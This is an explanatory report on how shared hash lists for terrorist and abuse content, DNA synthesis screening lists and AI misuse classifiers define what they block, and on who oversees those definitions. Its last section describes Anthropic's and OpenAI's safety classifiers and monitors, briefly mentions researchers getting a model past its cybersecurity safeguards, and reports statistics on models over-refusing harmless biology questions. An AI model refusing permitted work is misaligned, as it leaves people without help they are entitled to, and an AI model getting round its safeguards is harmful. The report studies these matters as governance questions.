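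The number of hashes grew by about 123,500 in 2025, while the number of distinct items stayed at about 408,000. So either most of the new hashes were for further versions of known items, or members deleted about as many items as they added.

About 92% of the hashes have behavioural labels:

| Behavioural label | Share of labelled hashes |
|---|---|
| Glorification of terrorist acts | 75.62% |
| Graphic violence | 16.02% |
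| Recruitment and instruction | 6.29% |
| Imminent credible threat | 2.07% |

Glorification, the largest category, is also the vaguest. GIFCT's 2022 definition covers content that "glorifies, praises, condones, or celebrates attacks after the fact". Most reviewers would recognise a video of a beheading, but they could easily disagree about whether a song condones one. In 2021, when the label applied to 72% of the database, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek listed its unclear definition among her concerns in slides for a talk. She also complained that outsiders could not tell what the database contained.

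About 2% of hashes have feedback from a second company, which nearly always agrees with the entry. For the other 98%, the only recorded judgement is from the company that added the hash. Other companies may have looked at a match and agreed without leaving feedback, or they may not have looked at all.

GIFCT gave more detail in 2022, when 34,014 hashes had feedback. For about 6% of them, or some 2,000, a company had indicated that the item did not meet the criterion. GIFCT warned against applying this rate to the whole database, because members comment when they have doubts rather than on a random sample, so the true error rate could well be lower.

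### When the original is gone

GIFCT has only the hashes and not the originals, so to check an entry against the criterion it has to ask the company that added it.

That company may no longer have the film. Platforms keep deleted posts for a limited period, partly so that users can appeal, and BSR notes that the US Stored Communications Act lets them keep most of this content for only 90 days. Under GIFCT's policy, the hash generally stays in the database even after the film is gone, so that platforms can catch new copies. The company can then see only the hash and the labels it chose, so it can't tell from the record whether it mislabelled a news clip as propaganda.

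In 2022 a company questioned two hashes that another member had added. The member that had added them reviewed them, found that they came from a music video that was "not violent, graphic, or explicit", and removed them. It also found hashes whose originals it no longer had, and removed those as a precaution. The mistake was corrected because a company questioned the hashes and at least one original still existed.

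Each new copy gives reviewers another chance to catch a mistake. If a user uploads the same music video to a different platform, a reviewer there can watch it and report the bad entry. The entries that match most often do the most harm, and they also get the most chances to be corrected. But this works only if platforms review their matches and tell each other what they find, and the 2% feedback rate suggests that they seldom tell each other.

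In 2022, GIFCT also asked several members to check random samples of their own hashes. They reported no significant quality errors, though a very small number of labels were wrong and even fewer hashes failed to meet the criterion. The companies were assessing their own work, and GIFCT published neither the sample sizes nor the error rates.

BSR found near-consensus that outsiders should review the database, but no agreement on how. Each company could keep the original files behind its hashes for inspectors, or GIFCT could collect them all in one place. Either archive would need exceptions to laws against holding such material, and a central one would be an attractive target for thieves. A third option, which BSR considered the most feasible in the short term, was to compare the hashes with an outside collection of known terrorist content. This would be better at confirming good entries than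 at finding bad ones, because a hash with no match could come from a harmless video or from a terrorist film that the collection lacks.

### The "content cartel" objection

In economics, a cartel is a group of competitors who agree not to compete, usually on price. Douek's *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020) applied the term to platforms that jointly decide what to remove. She warned of "unaccountable content cartels" that would be as troubling as one unaccountable monopoly. If a single platform wrongly deletes a video, its maker can post it elsewhere, but an error in a shared list can get the video removed from every platform that uses the list. Douek also examined what could make such cooperation acceptable.

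Human rights organisations had been raising similar concerns since the database began in 2016. In February 2020, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and 16 other groups wrote to GIFCT's founding companies (reprinted in CDT's *Civil society letter to Nick Rasmussen*, 2020). They objected to a shared content-removal tool that "cannot be objectively evaluated" from outside. They feared that it would hide evidence of war crimes, and that small companies without enough reviewers would delete every match. They asked for an independent audit and for an archive of the original content to make the audit possible, and they declined to join GIFCT's advisory committee.

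BSR's findings support some of this. A few large companies had contributed most of the hashes, so their view of what counts as terrorist content could spread to other companies. Large companies told BSR that they treated the database as a source of tips, whereas it greatly increased the amount that small companies removed. But people familiar with small companies disputed the claim about automatic deletion, saying that these companies often lack the software to automate moderation and so have people review the matches.

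GIFCT replies on its page about the database that it "does not dictate" how members use hashes. Every company applies its own rules, and some use only certain categories of hashes. GIFCT has also published its taxonomy, so outsiders can at least debate the criterion.

The first reply answers the cartel charge well where a person reviews each match, because one company's mistake then has to get past a reviewer at the next. It is much weaker for companies that delete matches automatically, and outsiders don't know which companies do. Publishing the taxonomy helps with a different problem by letting critics object to wording such as "condones", but they still can't find out how companies have applied it to particular videos.

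Giving up shared hashes would also have drawbacks. In October 2025 the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups and academics, held a discussion of hash databases. Its *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) records that speakers worried about government pressure and about lists gradually spreading to new uses. But one participant thought the risks to human rights were probably larger if platforms did not use such tools at all, particularly for protecting children and preventing violence.

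### Which reforms have happened

GIFCT has carried out several of the changes that BSR recommended in 2021. In January 2022 it published *What is the hash-sharing database?*, an explanation for the public. The same year it took over management of the database from Meta, and it ended access for five companies that were not members.

| BSR's recommendation | What GIFCT has reported |
|---|---|
| Explain publicly how the database works | Done in 2022 |
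| Plan its long-term management, then with Facebook | GIFCT took over in 2022 |
| Publish figures on entries and disputes | Partly done: totals and labels, but not which company added what |
| Consider suspending heavily disputed entries automatically | No such change reported |
| Have outsiders review the entries every year | No such review reported; members checked samples of their own in 2022 |

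GIFCT also added two elected board seats, a reform it links to BSR's assessment. It changed its bylaws in 2024 and held the election in 2025. The three founding companies still have the majority.

The results of a more recent review are less clear. In 2024, researchers from START, a terrorism research consortium based at the University of Maryland, led a working group on the database and its criterion. According to a summary of GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, GIFCT would implement the recommendations "throughout 2025". In the database chapter of its 2025 report, GIFCT does not say which ones it implemented, but it announces a new group to discuss improvements in 2026. GIFCT had planned to raise the share of hashes with feedback, which was 1.6% in 2022 and about 2% at the end of both 2024 and 2025.

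### The Internet Watch Foundation's list

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British body that compiles hashes of child sexual abuse images, writes all the entries on its list itself, rather than letting the companies that use the list add them. Its staff look at every image and video before it goes on the list and assign it a category from English sentencing guidelines, from A (most serious) to C (least serious), according to the sexual activity it shows. A separate team then checks their decisions.

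According to the IWF's *All-time hash data*, its list had 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025. IWF staff assessed 514,831 images and videos that year and added 317,101 of them. The rest went through further checks or received more detailed labels. The IWF also exchanges hashes with the British government's Child Abuse Image Database, which the police use, and IWF staff grade the images from that database too.

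The law makes the work easier but doesn't settle every case. An image of a 17-year-old is illegal and a similar image of an 18-year-old may not be. Assessors often can't tell the difference by looking, so they may need police information about who the person is. These cases depend on a fact that somebody may know, whereas people can agree on all the facts about a video and still dispute whether it "condones" terrorism.

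Because the IWF can legally keep the originals, a second assessor can open the image behind an old entry and grade it again.

### The Wikipedia page

The IWF's best-known controversy concerned an older list, which contained web addresses for internet providers to block. On 5 December 2008 it added a Wikipedia article about *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the German rock band Scorpions, whose original cover showed a naked young girl. *2008 IWF action* (2008), a discussion by Wikipedia's editors on the site's administrators' noticeboard, records that several large British providers then blocked the article and the page with the image. IT Pro's *IWF does U-turn on Wikipedia porn blacklist* (2008) reported that, according to Wikipedia, this cut off more than 95% of British internet users from the article. As a side effect, many of them could no longer edit any Wikipedia page.

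After Wikipedia objected, the IWF went through its appeals procedure and again concluded that the image was potentially illegal (MarkJ, 2008, *Internet Watch Foundation U-Turns on Wikipedia Block*). The IWF's board still took the page off the list, citing the context, how long the image had existed and its wide availability (The Register, 2008). The board admitted that an effort to make such images harder to find had had "the opposite effect". *Some thoughts on the IWF / Wikipedia debacle* (McIntyre, 2008) counts five days from start to finish.

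The legal test gave the same answer both times, so the board must have decided on other grounds. Some lawyers thought it should have kept the entry. *Why the IWF was wrong to lift its ban*, an editorial by the legal news service Out-Law News, called the removal a mistake made under pressure. The fame of an image is irrelevant if the list is meant to contain whatever breaks the law, but if the list is meant to make abuse images harder to find, an entry that leads thousands of people to look for one defeats its purpose. The IWF did not state in its published criterion which aim should take priority.

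The case was also unusual because outsiders could judge the entry. The image was on Amazon, and the block caused visible trouble on one of the world's most popular websites. Few people would notice, or be able to investigate, a mistaken entry for an obscure page.

### Does a tighter definition help?

A legal definition makes honest mistakes rarer, and easier to settle when somebody finds them. It also suits hash matching for most child abuse images. A hash identifies a file but contains nothing about who posted it or why, and these images are illegal almost regardless of who has them. For terrorist material, however, context often determines whether it breaks a law or a platform's rules, as Tech Against Terrorism's *Understanding hash list sizes* explains. An execution video may be propaganda on a supporter's page and evidence on a human rights group's page. Both copies have the same hash,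 so a match can't distinguish them, however well the criterion is worded.

But a definition can't show that the list-keeper follows it, which was one of the critics' objections to Apple's scanning plan.

An inspector with access to the originals could measure carelessness in a few weeks by checking a random sample. If the inspector checked 3,000 entries from a list of 3.2 million and found none that broke the definition, they could be 95% confident that no more than about one entry in 1,000 is wrong. The result depends on a definition clear enough for the inspector and the list-keeper to agree on what an error is.

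The same inspection would probably miss deliberate abuse. If somebody had secretly added the hashes of forty opposition leaflets to the list, a sample of 3,000 would have less than a 4% chance of including at least one of them. The inspector would have to open about 55,000 images to have an even chance of finding one.

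## Lists of DNA sequences of concern: who decides what is screened

Governments publish the names of the viruses, bacteria and toxins they consider most dangerous, but companies that make DNA to order need DNA sequences to check orders against. Private bodies have done most of the work of turning the names into sequences since the mid-2000s, and so have decided much of what companies flag. In November 2026 the US government told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to keep a list of such sequences for federally funded research.

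### How a company screens an order

Suppose a university laboratory orders a viral gene from a DNA synthesis company for a vaccine project. The company's similarity search ranks the closest known sequences, with a score and a source organism for each. The search usually also compares the protein the order encodes with known proteins. If a match satisfies the matching rule, the software flags the order and the company holds it.

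A reviewer with training in biology then works out what the customer has ordered. If it is a housekeeping gene, which does a routine job in the cell, the reviewer clears it. If it is part of a dangerous virus, the company checks that the customer's laboratory exists, that the customer works there and that the research explains the order. It may also ask the university's biosafety officer to vouch for the project. The company can then make the DNA, refuse the order or report it to the authorities.

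The vaccine laboratory did order part of a dangerous virus, so the flag was correct even though nobody did anything wrong. Such orders are common because the people with the best reasons to study a pathogen need its genes. A match is therefore more like being on the Selectee List than the No Fly List. It leads to a closer look, and the company usually decides whether to fill the order based on what it learns about the customer.

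In 2006, a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequately vetting the buyer, according to Melissa Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026).

### From organism names to sequences

Two public lists supply most of the names. The US select agent list covers organisms and toxins that laboratories may hold only under federal rules. The Departments of Health and Human Services (HHS) and Agriculture maintain it and change it through rules open to public comment. The Australia Group, an informal body of more than 40 governments, agrees on common lists of pathogens and toxins for export control, which members then write into national law. The United States does this through its Commerce Control List.

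These lists are far more open than the terrorist watchlist. Anyone can read that the anthrax bacterium is a select agent, and a scientist who disagrees with the listing can write to the government.

Turning a name on the official list into database entries takes further decisions, most of them private. The compiler has to choose which strains to include, since the genomes of two strains can differ considerably. Someone has to find and correct records in public sequence collections that are labeled with the wrong organism. A genome also has long stretches that have nothing to do with disease, which the compiler can keep or leave out. Each choice changes which orders the software flags, while the official list of names stays the same.

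The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an association of synthesis companies, translates the select agent list, the Australia Group's lists and other national lists into a database of sequences, the Regulated Pathogen Database. Members compare their orders with it. Other companies buy screening software from firms that compile their own databases.

The Common Mechanism is a free, open-source alternative. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, led its development, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), based in Geneva, now runs it. The software compares each order with sequences that its curators consider hazardous, then checks whether the known sequence closest to the order comes from a regulated organism. It clears some matches using a list of low-concern sequences, such as housekeeping genes. IBBIS wants companies, including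 small ones that could not afford to build their own tool, to have a shared baseline.

Outsiders can read the Common Mechanism's code and see how it reaches a result. Commercial databases are usually closed, partly for business reasons and partly because a database with notes on what each sequence does could help an attacker.

### Where a sequence comes from, or what it does

A taxonomic criterion asks whether a sequence comes from a listed organism. The US government's version is called Best Match. Let *L* be the set of regulated organisms and toxins, and let *B*(*s*) be the source of the known sequence that most resembles a stretch *s* of the order. The stretch is a sequence of concern if

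*B*(*s*) ∈ *L*

The anthrax bacterium's housekeeping genes closely resemble those of its harmless relatives in the soil. If a researcher orders one of these genes, it may match the anthrax bacterium's version better than any other by only a few letters of DNA. Under Best Match, the gene then counts as a sequence of concern, although it cannot make anybody ill.

American officials knew of this problem and wrote an exception into the definition. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *6 Key Actions for Compliance* (2025), a guide to the 2024 federal rules, a sequence was excluded only if it was identical to one found in an unregulated organism or toxin. A housekeeping gene that differed by one letter from the version in a harmless relative still met the definition. The guide also describes "exempted sequences", which met the definition but posed no known risk. Companies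 could identify these themselves, so each had to decide whether to exempt such a gene.

The opposite mistake happens when a harmful gene comes from an organism on no list. If a bacterium that no government regulates makes a potent toxin, Best Match traces the toxin's gene to that bacterium and lets the gene through. A newly discovered virus is also missing from the lists until somebody names it, assesses it and adds it.

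A functional criterion is instead based on whether the sequence contributes to disease or toxicity, whatever organism it comes from. It classifies both of these cases correctly, but only if someone knows what the gene does.

| What the customer orders | Taxonomic criterion | Functional criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Toxin gene from a listed bacterium | Flag | Flag |
| Housekeeping gene from a listed bacterium | Flag, unless an exception applies | No flag |
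| Toxin gene from an unlisted bacterium | No flag | Flag |
| Gene of unknown function from a listed virus | Flag | Depends on the rule for unknown genes |

The last row shows the main weakness of the functional criterion. Many genes of dangerous organisms have never been tested, so a list-keeper must either flag all of them, which brings back much of the taxonomic criterion, or ignore them and risk missing harmful ones. A gene's effect can also depend on context. A protein that helps a bacterium cling to human cells contributes to disease in that bacterium but may do nothing on its own, so two competent biologists can disagree about whether its gene belongs on the list.

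Such arguments are rarer when the criterion is taxonomic. People may dispute whether a virus should be on the list, but once it is listed, measurement mostly settles whether a sequence came from it. GIFCT gave up some of this certainty when it moved from a UN list of groups to labels for behaviour.

In practice, screening tools start from listed organisms, remove genes that experts consider harmless and add some hazardous genes from unlisted organisms. This is sensible, but the published list of organisms then describes only part of what a company flags.

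### Who has set the American criterion

Private companies acted on screening before the government did. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. By the mid-2000s, private groups had written screening software for companies to use voluntarily, and synthesis companies were forming consortia.

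In 2006 a federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended official guidance, and HHS issued it in 2010. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, it was the first national guidance of its kind in the world. It recommended checking customers and comparing orders with the select agent list and the Commerce Control List.

The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* describes how companies in the IGSC used a different method from HHS's Best Match. Under Best Match, software looked only at the single closest match. Under the IGSC's method, "Top Homology", a person reviewed the full list of matches and judged whether any was a threat. Best Match gave every company the same clear rule and needed less labour, while Top Homology let an expert notice something further down the list. HHS acknowledged the scientific criticism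 of Best Match but replied that it would be hard to write clear and consistent criteria for when a person should take a second look, which implies that it chose Best Match partly because the rule was easy to state.

| Date | Who set the criterion | What companies should flag | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | HHS | Best matches to regulated organisms and toxins | Voluntary |
| 2023 | HHS | The same, and where possible other sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity | Voluntary |
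| April 2024 | White House science office | Much the same, with a review of the definition due by October 2026 | Condition of federal research funding |
| November 2026 | White House, with NIST as list-keeper | Whatever NIST's list and algorithm identify | Condition of federal research funding, with penalties |

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) after President Biden's executive order on artificial intelligence. The framework presented screening as a way to manage the risks of AI in biology. It kept the taxonomic definition and asked companies to "make efforts" to screen for harmful sequences from unregulated sources. According to the Center for Health Security, a group of agencies that OSTP would choose was to reassess the definition before October 13, 2026.

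In May 2025, President Trump directed agencies to revise or replace the framework through Executive Order 14292. HHS's preparedness office posted a notice to that effect at the top of its page, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline and about three weeks after the framework's own definition was due for reassessment. Before it came out, Epstein and colleagues called the path forward "uncertain".

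The executive branch wrote every version in the table, as it did the tests for the terrorist watchlist. Unlike those tests, each version was public from the day it appeared.

### What is in force in December 2026

The new American policy is official, but most of it has not yet taken effect. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) gives its main terms. People and organisations with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA) with a tool that NIST has verified. They must also check their customers and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified tool has authorised, except for limited offline use under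 conditions that NIST verifies.

The government is phasing in these duties over 340 days, so the policy takes full effect in October 2027. According to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), the policy has already replaced the 2024 framework, but the voluntary 2023 HHS guidance remains in place until the policy takes full effect and supersedes the relevant parts. In December 2026, an American synthesis company may therefore still ignore the HHS guidance, but it has to prepare for the new requirements.

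NIST will maintain the list and the algorithm for identifying sequences of concern. It will also write the screening standards, verify that tools meet them, and test tools and suppliers by trying to evade their screening. HHS, working with the Department of Agriculture, will keep a separate public list of qualifying suppliers.

This arrangement gives NIST a great deal of control. If it adds an entry, every verified tool will presumably have to flag it, and NIST will also judge whether the tools do so correctly. A single list-keeper can correct a bad entry for everybody at once, which GIFCT's members cannot do for each other, but it can also spread a mistake to every supplier. The policy calls for a review at least every four years. That is a long time in a field where researchers keep finding new viruses and learning what genes do, though NIST could update its list between reviews.

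The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that serve both covered and uncovered customers may choose to screen everyone, but nothing requires them to. NTI, which developed a screening tool and campaigns for mandatory screening, wants Congress to cover all suppliers and to have the Commerce Department write the rules while NIST tests the tools. Different bodies would then set the requirements and do the testing, although NIST is part of the Commerce Department.

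Several bills are before Congress. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act would require screening by all companies that sell to US customers, with audits and adversarial tests, according to *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favour of such a law. Another bill would have NIST develop technical standards.

In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published screening guidance in October 2024. The guidance was voluntary when issued, and the department can revise it without a vote in Parliament.

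The European Commission proposed a binding EU law on December 16, 2025. Its *European Biotech Act* (2025) argued that "divergent or absent national rules" on screening raise costs, disadvantage some competitors and weaken prevention. Those national differences will last until the act takes effect. Companies would have to screen orders and verify who their customers are and why they need what the act calls "biotechnology products of concern", according to IQVIA's *The EU's Biotech Act Proposal* (2026). *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, adds that the duties would extend to benchtop machines and that an Advisory Group on Biosecurity would monitor emerging risks, including those from AI models used in biology. An advisory group can recommend a new entry, but a body with legal authority, normally the Commission or the legislature in EU law, has to add it.

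Organism lists already have legal force through export controls in all three places. Exporters need a licence for some genetic material from listed pathogens, whether or not any rule requires them to screen.

Hopkins expects American rules to spread through trade, because foreign companies will have to meet them to sell to American customers. If that happens, NIST's list could affect what a laboratory in Lyon or Auckland can order without extra questions, even though neither would have a say in the list.

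### Why companies disagree about the same order

One company may ship a gene to a researcher within a week, while another asks for paperwork for the same order. The companies may screen against different lists of organisms, such as the select agent list and the Australia Group's lists, which overlap but are not identical. They may also have chosen different sequences to represent the same organism, or exempted different housekeeping genes. Even when their software produces the same matches, one company's reviewer may be more cautious than the other's.

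Toolmakers needed a common test before they could measure such differences. *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes a pilot that an IGSC working group began in 2023. Four toolmakers (Aclid, Battelle, NTI and Raytheon BBN) and the synthesis companies Twist and IDT ran their tools on the same sequences from selected regulated organisms and compared the results.

NIST then ran a blinded test, in which the tool makers did not have the answers. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (2025) reports that the tools flagged over 95% of the sequences of concern, and that 97% of all their classifications were correct. The remaining disagreements came from differences in definitions and methods.

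An even larger test found less agreement. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* (2026) describes a set of 1.1 million test sequences from pathogens and toxins on the Australia Group's lists, their unregulated relatives, common laboratory organisms and artificial constructs. Four screening systems gave the same answer on more than 80% of the sequences, so at least one system differed on up to 220,000.

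The two results conflict less than they seem to, because four tools that are each wrong on a different 3% of sequences would all agree on only 88%. The larger collection also included many close relatives of dangerous organisms, which are the hardest cases. Most customers never order anything close to a regulated pathogen, so neither percentage predicts how often companies disagree about everyday orders.

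Agreement among the four systems does not show that an answer is right, either, because they rely on many of the same public data and could all be missing the same harmful gene. The project therefore used their shared answers only as a starting point. Experts and other interested parties then reviewed the results and wrote a rubric, a set of rules for deciding which sequences a tool should flag. The rubric covers human viruses with pandemic potential, controlled toxins and important classes of low-risk genes. It does not yet settle every case on the Australia Group's lists, but it gives companies a stated reason for many decisions that each had made privately.

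The firms that sell screening tools have helped write the tests that buyers and regulators will use to judge them. Few other people have the expertise, and competitors have some incentive to catch one another's mistakes. But the firms also share an interest in a standard that their existing products can meet, and Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator, among the problems lawmakers need to address. NIST's new powers make this more important, because a tool that fails NIST's test will lose the suppliers who serve federally funded customers.

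In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published a standard that covers sequence screening, and the IGSC updated its protocol. A company that follows both may still have to decide whether a laboratory's explanation is good enough.

### Who pays for a wider list

The cost of an entry depends on how many people order something that matches it. If entry *i* matches *n*ᵢ orders a year and each review costs *c*, then the yearly cost of reviews, ignoring orders that match several entries, is

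*c* × (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + *n*₃ + …)

A list could double in length with almost no extra work if hardly anybody orders the new sequences, but one badly chosen entry that matches a popular laboratory gene could create more work than all the others together.

Moving from taxonomy to function as the basis for the list can widen it in one place and narrow it in another, which offsets part of the added review work. In an invented example, a company receives 100,000 orders a year and flags 1% of them, and each review takes half an hour, for a total of 500 hours a year. A broader criterion adds 2,000 flags, which raises the total to 1,500 hours and requires more than half of another full-time reviewer. But if 600 of the original flags were for housekeeping genes and the new criterion exempts them, the company saves 300 of those hours.

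Suppliers pay for the reviewers, software and records. Customers face delays, paperwork and perhaps higher prices. Universities take on some of the work too. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects the new American policy to greatly increase biosafety officers' workload, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), which draws on coverage in the journal *Science*. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole university and cost it federal funding for up to five years.

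NIST will not pay for any of these reviews, but it is more likely than the Threat Screening Center to hear about bad entries. Scientists know when a company is holding their order and can ask why, and suppliers can count how many flags a new entry causes.

Companies that screen carefully also have to compete with companies that do not. The preamble to the 2026 policy acknowledges this competition, which helps explain why major American synthesis companies have endorsed a law that would cover the whole market. In June 2026, researchers, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening in an *Open Letter* (2026) reported by GEN, a biotechnology magazine. A universal rule would prevent suppliers in that market from winning customers by skipping screening, though it would not make screening cheaper.

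Maintaining the list also costs money. NIST's duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding", and Wang says the government has not provided enough money for them. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, warned that the agency has a great deal to do in a short time. If NIST lacks the staff to maintain the list, companies could go on reviewing harmless genes that it should have exempted, and a newly discovered virus could be missing from the list.

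## Classifiers in place of lists: how AI companies define misuse

People can word a request for help with a biological weapon in too many ways to list. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, therefore each write a description of the misuse they want to stop. Each company then trains a classifier, an AI model that scores how likely a text is to fit its description. The description is the criterion, and the classifier replaces both the target list and the matching rule.

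### From a written policy to a blocked answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds such a monitor. Its staff begin with a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language that covers both permitted and restricted content. In an example about chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted but purifying restricted chemicals is not. The permitted categories are essential for keeping the classifier from refusing too much.

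A language model then writes requests and answers that fit the rules, and software translates and rewords them to produce more. The researchers add harmless exchanges collected from contractors and train the classifiers on the mixture. Model-written examples, more than anyone is likely to read, therefore determine most of what a phrase like "restricted chemicals" means in practice.

One classifier checks the user's request. Another reads Claude's answer while Claude is writing it and keeps estimating whether the complete answer would be harmful. If *f* is the trained classifier, *x* is the text so far and *τ* is the threshold, the system stops the answer when

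*f*(*x*) > *τ*

Suppose the classifier *f* gives an answer about how a snake's venom works a score of 0.3. The user receives the answer if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.2. A hash scanner also has a threshold, but it has a list *D* whose entries people can count and delete. The classifier's closest equivalent to *D* is the millions of numbers inside *f*, none of which stands for a particular forbidden request.

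OpenAI also combines automated and human checks. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, from June 2025, described monitors on every product that used the company's frontier models. A blocked answer triggers an automated review, people look at some cases, and OpenAI can suspend the account.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives more detail. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, then places the answer in a "threat taxonomy", the company's classification of harmful uses, and blocks high-risk answers. Anthropic now saves computing power in a similar way. According to its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a lightweight check of Claude's internal activity screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier.

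### What outsiders can read

Both companies publish their general rules and keep the working definitions to themselves:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Public | Public |
| Broad categories | Public, such as virology and toxicology | Public, such as troubleshooting experiments on respiratory viruses |
| Detailed definition | Constitutions from the 2025 research are public; the current biology one is not | Threat taxonomy withheld |
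| Training examples | Method public, examples withheld | Types of source public, examples withheld |
| Thresholds in live products | Withheld | Withheld |
| Error rates | Rates from research; for Fable 5, only the size of the improvement | Results of internal tests and one outside test |

Sharma and colleagues say they omitted some details to protect the system. OpenAI says its card is only a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report because the full report contains information attackers could use.

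The companies' own staff can change the definitions. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution for Claude Fable 5, which it had released to the public in June. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes, but does not name them or whoever approved the final wording. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide whether the safeguards are sufficient for a launch. That procedure covers the safeguards as a whole, and OpenAI's card does not specify who may edit the taxonomy afterwards.

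A few outsiders see more than the public does. OpenAI showed its detailed attack scenarios to selected third parties and let four private testing firms see which stage of its safeguards had blocked a request. NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI's earlier system card for ChatGPT Agent, and the outside testing behind it, as valuable transparency.

Anthropic has had a less favourable review. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, from September 2026, objects that the company disclosed no independent assessment of its non-public evidence on chemical and biological risk, though it had given outsiders a version of the model to review for other risks. The objection is about how dangerous the model is rather than what the classifier blocks, but without that evidence, outsiders can't judge whether such a broad restriction is necessary.

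### No entry to strike off

The IWF reversed its block on a Wikipedia article by taking one address off its list. Anthropic has no equivalent remedy if its classifier wrongly blocks a question about storing vaccines. It can add similar questions to the training data and retrain, but that may change how the classifier treats other questions. It can raise the threshold, but that also lets through other answers with the same score. Or it can exempt the person who asked, but the classifier would still block the question for everyone else.

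Retraining can also move the boundary when nobody has changed the policy. In an invented example, an answer about how vaccine makers weaken a virus scores 0.48, just under the blocking threshold of 0.5. After the company retrains the classifier to catch something unrelated, the same answer scores 0.53 and the system blocks it, although the rules still permit it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a follow-up to the 2025 work, lists teaching classifiers "the intended decision boundary" among the tasks for future research, which implies that the boundary a classifier learns may not match the intended one.

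Something like this happened with Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic retrained the classifier to block that behaviour, but admitted in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the new version also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic presented this as a side effect of the fix that it would try to reduce, not as a decision that debugging was misuse.

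A classifier is easier to check than a secret list in one respect, because any user can submit a question and see whether it is blocked, whereas a traveller can't test names against the No Fly List. *Fable5 classifier FPR*, an independent test, put 120 exam questions to Fable 5. The blocked questions included one about which of taste, hearing and smell is a chemical sense, and another about how long muscles take to restore an energy store after hard exercise. But the results apply only to those questions and that version of the classifier, and a biologist who tries borderline questions at OpenAI risks an account review.

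Such tests work only if users can tell when a safeguard has intervened. The first version of the *System Card* for Fable 5, as quoted in a discussion on the website Hacker News, announced a new category for requests for help in developing frontier language models. Anthropic planned to make Claude less effective at such work, with safeguards that "will not be visible to the user". An engineer would have received worse help without knowing why. Anthropic then changed the plan, and the revised card, reproduced as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, describes switching these requests to one of the company's Opus models, as its other safeguards do.

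The new category came from concern that AI models were speeding up their own development. Anthropic could extend its monitoring from weapons and hacking to a branch of computer engineering on its own authority, and the public learned of the change because Anthropic included it in the card.

### How often harmless requests are blocked

In Sharma and colleagues' test on real traffic, the improved classifiers raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 more refusals per million requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for the newer system, or 500 per million. Very few users are trying to make weapons, so most of these refusals were probably mistakes.

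However, the average refusal rate over all users is a poor guide to the rate for biologists. If 1% of requests were about biology and every refused request was among them, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean the system refused one biology request in twenty.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra's safeguards on biology requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. These figures include evasive answers as well as open refusals.

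The companies accept this drawback because they fear missing misuse more. Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI told Axios that neither 99% accuracy nor one failure in 100,000 would be enough and that the company needed "near perfection" (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

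Anthropic therefore released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Its classifiers are meant to catch dual-use requests, which could serve either medicine or weapons, and a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless. When a biology question triggers the classifier, a less capable Opus model normally answers it, but the independent tester, who used Anthropic's coding tool, got only an error message.

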